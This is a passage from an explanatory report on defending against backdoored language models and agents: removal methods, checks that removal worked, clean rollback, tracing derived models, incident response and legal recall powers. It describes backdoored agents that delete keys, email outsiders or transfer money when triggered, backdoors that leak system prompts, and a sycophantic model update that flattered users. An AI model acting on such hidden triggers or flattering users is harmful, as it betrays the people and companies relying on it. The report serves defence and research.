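| Several trigger words that must all appear (Llama 2) | 100% (91%) | 100% (93%) | 14% (79%) | 83% (90%) | 3% (93%) |
| A trigger word added by editing weights (Llama 2) | 100% (74%) | 9% (94%) | 38% (75%) | 4% (75%) | 5% (84%) |
| A trigger spread over a conversation (DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion weights) | 75% (74%) | 55% (84%) | 85% (74%) | 26% (76%) | 16% (85%) |

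BEEAR almost removed one backdoor and barely affected another in the same model, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Clean fine-tuning was just as uneven. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model has wouldn't know which result to expect.

### Merging with a clean model

Lethe was the most consistent method in this comparison, which its own developers ran. It dilutes the backdoor by averaging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. The defender makes the clean model by training a LoRA adapter for the original pretrained model on about 10% of the clean training data. At run time, Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

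Let $W$ be the original weights, $f$ the change from the supplier's honest fine-tuning, $b$ the backdoor and $c$ the defender's clean fine-tuning. A simple average of the two models is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W+c)+\tfrac{1}{2}(W+f+b)=W+\tfrac{1}{2}c+\tfrac{1}{2}f+\tfrac{1}{2}b$$

Lethe's default method averages along a curve, but the idea is the same. Halving the backdoor's weights can reduce its success by much more than half, because the trigger may no longer be strong enough to change the answer. In the first test in the table, merging alone reduced attack success from 100% to 13%, the definitions alone reduced it only to 98%, and the two together reduced it to 3%.

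If the original model already contains the backdoor, averaging the two models leaves all of $b$ in place. Lethe therefore suits a company that gave a trusted model to an outside firm for fine-tuning, which is the situation Chen and colleagues had in mind. It can't be relied on to remove a backdoor introduced by poisoned pretraining data.

The models usually lost little of their ordinary ability, but in one test DeepSeek-R1's score on clean conversations fell from 93% to 79%. Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe against an attacker who anticipated the merge. On Llama 2, Lethe reduced this attacker's success rate from 100% to 15%, which still left a usable backdoor.

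### Pruning selected neurons

Li and colleagues designed DeCNIP to disable only the neurons that a backdoor needs. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The method first searches for three-token strings that have the same effect as the trigger. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without such a string, and greatly reduces the weights of neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign, which are about 0.1% of neurons on average.

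Across five models and four attacks, pruning reduced the success rate of the original triggers from 65% to 2.5%. It was less effective on Llama 2, where attack success fell from 82% to about 10%. On the 70-billion-parameter version of that model, it fell from 57% to 7%. The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. Safety fine-tuning worked almost as well as pruning on Qwen3-8B, reducing attack success from 65% to 3%, but left it at 54% on Llama 2.

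The researchers kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger. An ordinary defender couldn't measure that without knowing the trigger, which the method supposedly doesn't require. The strings were mostly gibberish unrelated to the real triggers. Hughes and colleagues found that similar searches find jailbreaks that also work on clean models, so DeCNIP may partly be strengthening the model's refusals in general. That would still help against these backdoors, but not against one that uploads a file during an ordinary coding task.

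The right amount to reduce the weights is also somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues list the multiplier as 0.01 in their settings but recommend 0.1 elsewhere, and they found that very low values badly damaged the models.

### Removing one backdoor by training against another

Removal is much easier for a defender who knows the trigger, because they can train the model to ignore it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method that edits the weights so that the model answers triggered prompts as if the trigger weren't there. The method requires the defender to know both the trigger and its position in the prompt.

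*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using the same approach when the trigger is unknown. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms, removing the known one may also disable the unknown one.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the unchanged text.

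In Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also removed the French one. Removing the backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB", left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors remained after nearly every removal attempt except training on their own triggers. A control run on the same amount of clean text, about 84 million tokens, had no effect on any of the backdoors.

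Bouger and colleagues also showed that the removals that worked on a given backdoor were those that changed the model's activations in a similar way to removing that backdoor directly. In Llama 3.1, the difference between the two changes had a correlation of 0.93 with the remaining attack success. A defender can't calculate this difference for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

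The method worked between some backdoors from pretraining and some added later, which is encouraging for defenders who don't know when the poisoning happened. But every trigger was three rare words, so the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in a row. That wouldn't help with a trigger such as a date or a topic.

### Decontaminating agents

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure with more varied triggers and more serious behaviour. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent for everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers included the user's location (such as Reykjavik), an internet address in a certain range, the language of the request (French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic) and a formal, bureaucratic style. The seven malicious actions included deleting security keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

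The researchers trained each backdoored agent to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting. They could then measure separately whether it recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the action.

The procedure had three steps. The researchers installed an "unknown" backdoor, then added a defensive one with a different trigger and a different action, and finally trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the defensive trigger. The defensive backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, the second step alone had these effects on the original backdoor:

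| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Erased (it worked at most about 5% of the time) | 56 |
| Rerouted (the agent still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original action) | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. The experiments used harmful actions for both backdoors, so a real defender should choose a harmless action for the defensive backdoor.

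The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's type could try several types, but would have to repeat the procedure for each.

The third step removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues tried two versions, training the agent either to carry on with the user's task or to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action. Afterward, the original backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. But relatively few of these runs had a backdoor that persisted through the second step, so the figures overstate the third step's effect. The first version also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks,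 which started at only 50% to 69%, by four percentage points.

The agent could stop carrying out a malicious action but still recognise its trigger. In the three models where the researchers tested this directly, the refusal version eliminated the defensive backdoor's action but left recognition at 100%. In another model, they found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers after cleaning, although the agent behaved normally. Recognition alone does no harm, but it might make the backdoor easier to restore.

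An attacker can make the procedure less effective by installing several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Removing the defensive backdoor then cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

Huang and colleagues also tested a defender who had discovered one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. This cleared the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases. In one of the exceptions, the researchers removed a backdoor triggered by an internet address, but the agent still transferred money every time another backdoor was triggered by French. Defenders who find and remove one backdoor therefore can't assume that the model has no others.

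How the attacker made the training examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues recreated five backdoors that had survived, using examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. A backdoor's success rate before repair may therefore be a poor predictor of how hard it will be to remove.

All these tests used one model, one benchmark and backdoors that weren't designed to survive this kind of cleaning. The procedure is worth trying if a company has to keep using a suspect model, but the results don't justify giving that model access to a bank account.

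### Checking that the backdoor is gone

In these studies, researchers could measure whether a repair worked because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only try likely inputs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the backdoor survived its repair. If its tests have a 5% chance of activating a surviving backdoor, a clean result lowers that estimate only to about 19%.

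A scanner can help check whether the repair worked, but only if it could have detected this backdoor before the repair. After adversarial training, tests with inputs that merely resemble the trigger also provide weaker evidence than before, because the model may now respond only to a closer match.

Before the repair, the company could plant a harmless backdoor of its own, then check whether the repair removes it without specifically targeting it. If the planted backdoor survives, the repair is probably inadequate. Its disappearance would be only mildly reassuring, because Bouger and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found backdoors that survived while others in the same model disappeared.

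Even with a known trigger, a few tests aren't enough to show that a backdoor has been removed. Huang and colleagues' banking tests had only 16 tasks, and a backdoor that failed on all 16 could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would again take about 300 triggered prompts without a success.

Those prompts should also include fragments of triggers, and triggers in different positions. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues tested responded to 2% of triggers placed near the start of a task but 20% of those placed at random points. Li and colleagues found that parts of a trigger sometimes worked better than the whole. Defenders should repeat the tests after any further training.

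### Returning to a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint from before the poisoning can't contain the backdoor, so a company that has one doesn't need to prove that a repair worked. But the company needs to know when the poisoning happened and have a record of the checkpoint's hash that the attacker couldn't have changed.

| Where the backdoor came from | What to return to | Work to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
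| A downloaded adapter | The base model without the adapter | Train or find another adapter |
| Weights edited in storage | A copy whose hash matches the record from before the edit | None |
| Poisoned examples of agent tasks | The last checkpoint before that training | Remove the bad examples and repeat the agent training |
| Poisoned pretraining data | A checkpoint from before the first poisoned document | Filter the data and repeat the rest of pretraining |
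| Unknown | A model with a separate history | All of the company's own fine-tuning |

The defender also has to find the poisoned data, or retraining will restore the backdoor. This could be very hard with pretraining data, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens. If those documents were spread evenly through the data, the model would encounter the hundredth after 40% of the training run. In their experiments, 100 documents didn't reliably install a backdoor, so a checkpoint from that point might behave normally. But it would already have been trained on some poisoned data, and returning to it would mean repeating the remaining 60% of the training.

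For an adapter or a small fine-tune, starting again is usually better than repair. Mada trained adapters for about $30 each, and even repair with Lethe requires the original model and some clean training data. Chen and colleagues' repair took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than two and a half hours for the full fine-tuning they tested. That saves a company little time, and it couldn't be sure the backdoor was gone.

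Repair makes more sense when the poison is in the pretraining data, because repeating that training is expensive. Most companies that download a model couldn't repeat it anyway, because they don't have the model's earlier checkpoints or training data. Their best option is often to switch to another developer's model and repeat their own fine-tuning. The original developer can retrain or repair the model, but neither will change the copies already downloaded.

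## Withdrawing a model after it has spread

How quickly a backdoored model goes out of use depends mainly on who holds the weights. The provider of a hosted model keeps them on its own servers, so it can move every customer to another version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a replacement, but nobody can revoke copies people have already downloaded.

### Replacing a hosted model

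In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, though the fault wasn't a backdoor. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

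The update was therefore gone about five days after the first users received it. A backdoor would probably last much longer because people would take longer to notice it. OpenAI's own tests had looked good, and the problem became obvious only because it affected ordinary conversations, which a backdoor with a rare trigger would leave unchanged.

The provider also has to roll back to a version from before the poisoning. OpenAI makes these updates by applying new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, so if the pretraining data was poisoned, the previous version could have the same backdoor.

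A provider that knows the trigger can block requests containing it while engineers prepare the replacement. It can also search its logs for earlier requests with the trigger to identify which customers to warn. The developer of a downloaded model can't block or search users' requests.

### Downloaded copies and the Log4j comparison

A model file keeps working after its publisher deletes the download page, even on a computer with no internet connection. Matsuoka compares withdrawing a model to patching widely used software, except that derived models and offline copies may stay in service.

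Ordinary software often has an updater that can deliver a fix. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding extension. A syntax error kept the instruction from running, and Amazon could publish a corrected version. Some programs that load models from Hugging Face also fetch the newest files in a repository, so a publisher could replace bad weights for those users. But an attacker who took over the publisher's account could use the same route, so careful companies specify the exact version they load. Those companies would have to install the replacement themselves.

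Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to write logs, shows how long a dangerous version can stay in use when each user has to replace it separately. The Log4Shell flaw, disclosed in December 2021, let an attacker run commands on a server by getting it to log a certain kind of text. The maintainers released a fix within days.

Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java libraries, has measured the share of Log4j downloads that are of vulnerable versions. It was 40% in 2022 and 13% almost three years after the flaw was discovered, according to SC Magazine UK's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. In 2025, four years after the fix, the share was still about 13%, or nearly 40 million of about 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025). Among the ten countries with the most developers, it ranged from 8% in Brazil and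 France to 29% in India, as Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports.

These figures are download counts, and an automated build can download the same file many times, so they don't show what share of running systems is vulnerable. Sonatype also sells tools for managing this problem, but its explanations are plausible. Many teams have Log4j only because another library depends on it, and teams rarely revisit a version number while the program works.

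Commons-lang, another library in the same report, may be a closer comparison for models. Moving from version 2.6 to a fixed version means rewriting code, and 99.88% of downloads were still vulnerable in the months after the fix. A company that replaces a model also has to test and adapt everything that relied on the old one.

A backdoored model could be harder to remove than the vulnerable versions of Log4j, because there may be no fixed version and the models derived from it have different names. But companies replace models far more often than logging libraries, because better models come out. Most copies might fall out of use within a couple of years without a recall. The rest would probably be inside products that nobody maintains.

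### Model families

Each time someone modifies a model, they create a new file with a new hash and usually a new name, so a search for the original won't find it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the links between models that publishers declare there.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derived models over five generations, and some other families contain chains of nearly 40 generations. Eighteen of the Granite derivatives came directly from IBM's model, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes. Quantized copies and adapters are generally much less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants, so someone trying to stop a backdoor from spreading further should contact the fine-tuners first.

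These counts are minimums because they leave out every undeclared or private copy. They may also leave out distilled models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. A student model trained on a teacher's answers can inherit the teacher's backdoor without inheriting any of its weights.

### Which copies inherit the backdoor

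An exact copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor. Fine-tuning can weaken it, as Zhan and colleagues found with their coding agents, but the result varies. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one that started clean, so the fine-tuner would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

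Quantization may leave a backdoor almost intact. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), attack success stayed above 90% in every format and above 99% in an 8-bit one. Detection fell from 2 successes in 10 attempts at full precision to none at 8 bits. Both successes came from Neural Cleanse, the patch-searching method for image classifiers, and the other four defences had already failed at full precision. The result shows only that one detector got worse, and it may not apply to scanners built for language models.

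Quantization can also activate a backdoor that was inactive in the published file, and whether it does can depend on the format. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well an attack designed for an 8-bit format carried over to a 4-bit one. The transfer score was 0.552 for one small translation model and 0.063 for another. Finding no backdoor in one quantized copy therefore doesn't show that the others are safe, and a withdrawal notice should cover every format.

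Merging a backdoored model with a clean one can dilute the backdoor, which is how the Lethe repair method works. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists merging among the existing defences but studies attacks that use it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) examines a backdoor that stays inactive until someone merges the model. The researchers also tested other changes to an 8-billion-weight Llama model carrying this backdoor. The attack never worked on the published version and worked less than 1% of the time after light fine-tuning. After 8-bit quantization, it worked on 92% of prompts with the trigger and 73% of prompts without it, partly because quantization had damaged the model's ordinary safety training.

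Distillation can copy a backdoor from a teacher model to its students, and how reliably it does so depends partly on the prompts used. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, built Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers that refused any request containing the trigger string "tq". They trained smaller students on the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the students gave the planted refusal 95% to 97% of the time. When it came at random positions, the rate ranged from 16% to 79%, depending on the model family.

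Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor almost as well without the teacher, from the same 150 triggered prompts paired with the refusal and human-written answers to the other prompts. Withdrawing the teacher therefore isn't enough if its answers remain in a dataset that others use. The risk is probably lower if the prompts don't contain the trigger. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple rare-word triggers didn't transfer unless the student had seen them, but they also cite evidence that traits can pass through unrelated answers when teacher and student share a base model.

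Distillation can also change where a trigger works. The Gemma teachers responded to "tq" anywhere in the request, but students trained on requests ending in "tq" responded only when it came at the end. A company checking a distilled model should therefore try the known trigger in several positions.

### How many descendants can be traced

For a rough idea of how many derived models a responder could find, suppose that a backdoored model has 1,000 direct derived models and that each of them has three descendants. Suppose also that publishers declare 70% of the links, and that whether one link is declared has no bearing on the next. All of these inputs are assumptions. The responder can find a direct derived model if its publisher named the original. To find one of its descendants, both links must be on record. The expected number is

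$$1{,}000 \times 0.7 + 3{,}000 \times 0.7^2 = 700 + 1{,}470 = 2{,}170$$

out of 4,000, or 54%. The result depends heavily on the share of declared links.

| Share of links declared | Models traceable, out of 4,000 | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,250 | 31% |
| 70% | 2,170 | 54% |
| 90% | 3,330 | 83% |

Long chains are worse. At 70%, a responder could trace a model ten generations from the original only about 3% of the time.

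Of the 1,830 missing models, 300 were derived directly from the original, but their publishers didn't name it. Each has on average about two descendants that name it as their parent, so if the responder identifies one of the 300 in some other way, such as by comparing weights, that adds about three models to the list. The remaining 900 don't name their parent, so the responder would have to find each one separately.

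Nobody has measured how often publishers name the base model they built on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of Hugging Face models through the base models that publishers named, so their method can't show how many links publishers left out.

Descriptions written by publishers can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple method that searches a model's description for other models' names. The method found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases without using the hub's base-model tags. However, Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

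In the *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) survey, 40.0% of respondents who publish models and 45.3% of those who use them named undocumented base models as one of the most serious barriers to tracing.

### Responding inside a company

When a company learns that the model behind its coding agent has a backdoor, the first step is to isolate the agent. Matsuoka recommends blocking outside network access, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents, making shared storage read-only, and isolating affected machines. These measures are emergency versions of the permission limits the company should already have, and they work even if nobody knows the trigger.

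The company then has to identify exactly what it was running. Besides the name on the download page, investigators need the hashes of the weights, any adapters, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the chat template, along with the version of the program that ran them. If the weights match a confirmed backdoored file, the company has the same backdoor. If they don't match, its copy may still be derived from the backdoored model, so the company should test it in isolation with the known trigger. It should also look for the model elsewhere in the company, including inside products it has bought.

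Before cleaning anything, the company should preserve the evidence, including the model files, the agent's memory and configuration, and the logs from outside the agent's control. An investigator who has only a clean new installation can't tell whether the cause was a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory or a prompt injection. The company should also keep its own copy of the download page and model, because the hub may remove them.

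Next, the company should revoke and replace every key and password the agent could have read, even if the logs show no theft, and end any login sessions that used them. Otherwise an attacker who already has a cloud key can keep using it after the model is removed. Matsuoka puts this step first in containment, which is right if the attacker may be using the keys now. Copying the logs needn't delay this step.

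The company can then replace the model. A repaired version might still contain the backdoor, so a clean checkpoint or a model with a separate training history is safer. The substitute may behave quite differently, because the company wrote its instructions and did its fine-tuning for the old model. For example, it may use a different format for tool calls or refuse requests that the old model accepted.

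Zhan and colleagues' results show that replacing a backdoored model with the clean original can lower or raise performance. Their clean 7-billion-weight model solved none of 300 software tasks, while the backdoored version solved 9% after the developer's training. A company that went back to the clean original would lose that ability until it repeated the training. The backdoor had badly damaged the 30-billion-weight model, so going back to the clean original would raise the score from 5% to 34%. The company should test the substitute on its own work before relying on it, and keep the backdoored one off in the meantime.

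Replacing the weights doesn't remove anything the old model left behind, such as a malicious instruction in the agent's memory or a change to a startup file that runs at the beginning of each session. In May 2026, malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud installed a startup command in coding agents' settings through about 323 software packages. The attack didn't involve a model backdoor, but it shows that malicious code in an agent's settings can survive a change of model. The chat template can also contain a backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that such a backdoor persists when the model reloads, so putting clean weights into the old package would leave the backdoor active.

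Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin is known, and reinstalling templates and extensions from approved versions. Restoring the whole memory database from a backup could bring the malicious instruction back. Other agents must not synchronise their old memories into the rebuilt one. The company should restore network and messaging access gradually, after tests with harmless bait files or accounts.

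The slowest step is probably reviewing the work the old model did. Code with a planted flaw can still do harm after the model is withdrawn, and so can a bad decision about a supplier or a loan. If the model handled 20,000 requests a day for 90 days, there are 1.8 million outputs to consider. If the company knows the trigger, it can search the logs and start with the requests that contained it.

If the company doesn't know the trigger, a random sample can't show that the remaining outputs are safe. Even if 300 sampled outputs showed no problem, just under 1% of all outputs could still be bad, which would be nearly 18,000. Reviewers should start with the outputs that could do the most harm, such as code that checks passwords or handles payments. The company also needs to find out whether anyone used the outputs to train another model.

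Finally, the company has to notify everyone affected, including customers, the model's publisher, the hub, and anyone it supplied with a derived model. It should do this as soon as it has useful information, without waiting for the full review. A notice should include the names and hashes of the affected files, the dates they were in use, and what the backdoor does.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the trigger. Users need it to test derived models, whose hashes don't match the original's. But as Matsuoka points out, a trigger is a reusable vulnerability in every copy, so publishing it lets other attackers use it against people who haven't replaced the model. A reasonable compromise is to publish the hashes immediately and give the trigger first to hubs and large users, then to everyone after a short delay. A long delay would mostly hurt smaller users, since the original attacker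 already knows the trigger and others may work it out.

Publishers can find some of these users by searching public code. Jewitt and colleagues found 167,959 applications on GitHub with code that loads a model. Publishers can't find private applications this way. Licence notices are little help, because even among applications using models that came with complete licence information, only 5.75% kept the required notice.

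### Hashes, signatures and lineage tests

Several kinds of record can help during this response, but they answer different questions.

| Record or test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | This file is identical to one already on record | Who made it, or whether it is related to a file with a different hash |
| Signature | Someone with a particular secret key approved this file, and it hasn't changed since | Whether the signer knew what the weights do |
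| Model bill of materials | What the publisher recorded about the base model, data and software | Whether the record is complete or true |
| Lineage test | Whether two models' weights are probably related | Whether either has a backdoor |

A poisoned model can have a valid signature because the signature depends only on the file and the key. If a developer pretrains a model without noticing 250 poisoned documents in the data, then signs the finished checkpoint, the signature will be valid even though the model has a backdoor. An attacker who gets into the release process could also get a malicious file signed. In the Amazon Q case, the build system automatically included the attacker's instruction in the official release, so a signature added at the end would have been valid.

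Signatures are still worth having because they stop an attacker from passing off an altered file as the developer's. They could also help with withdrawal if the developer published a signed list of revoked hashes and programs that run models refused to load any file whose hash is listed. This would work only for users whose programs check the list, and it wouldn't cover derived models with new hashes.

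Even basic checks are often missing. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, reports that publishers rarely sign models, that users rarely enforce checksums, and that some signatures don't cover the weights. Verma and Patel propose a standard that would add hashes of the weights, a fine-tuning history and behavioural test results to existing bills of materials.

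A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a withdrawal, its most useful entry is the base model, because a company could search all its bills for the backdoored model. That search works only if someone has recorded the base model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated bills of materials from the hub's metadata and deliberately left missing fields blank, because a real user would face the same gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that bills of materials for AI will stay theoretical until the missing data can be reliably recovered.

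Lineage tests try to determine from the models themselves whether they are related. Light fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the corresponding weights of parent and child remain close. Two models trained from different random starting points are unlikely to match this closely. A test can therefore reveal a relationship that a publisher left out.

Working out a model's whole family tree is harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model has one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. But a merged model has at least two parents, and many companies keep intermediate versions private. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested a method on a wider range of descendants of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, including merged models and adapters. Any test that compares weights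 can miss a distilled model, because the student may have started from a different model. A match from any of these methods identifies a model to test for the backdoor, but doesn't show that the model still has it.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They are strongest for the largest models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

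National market surveillance authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the products built on these models. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. This is probably the more realistic way to deal with a small backdoored model inside a commercial product.

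The AI Act's obligations for providers may not apply to the person who added the backdoor. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. An adapter that costs $30 to train would use far less than that. The Act also defines a recall as an effort to get a system back from its users or disable it, and a developer can't do either to a file on someone else's computer.

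The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that an attacker is actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. A company that sells a coding agent would probably have to report a backdoor once someone used it, but not one that a scanner found before any attack.

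Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep a software bill of materials, fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, and tell a component's maintainer when they find a vulnerability in it. They will also have to correct, withdraw or recall products that don't meet the requirements. It is less clear how the Act applies to a model file on its own, because it defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers. The Act doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially.

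Model hubs can act faster than any authority. A hub can disable a repository within hours and use the file's hash to block identical uploads. It could also find derived models through the links their publishers declare and put warnings on them, leaving the publishers to show that the backdoor is gone. That would be better than deleting them all, since some may no longer have the backdoor and companies may depend on them. But a hub can't delete copies outside its own site, and it may not know who has them if people downloaded the model without logging in.

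In the United States, as of December 2026, no federal law gives an agency a general power to order the withdrawal of an AI model. Some agencies can act within their own fields. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of dangerous medical devices, including those that contain AI. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models in settlements over misused data, including one in 2021 with the photo app company Everalbum, but such an order binds only the company concerned. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but doesn't create a recall power.

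The Commerce Department can also ban technology from companies linked to countries it classes as foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, prohibiting new sales and, later, software updates in the United States. It could conceivably do the same to a foreign model developer, but the Kaspersky ban let customers keep using software they had already installed.
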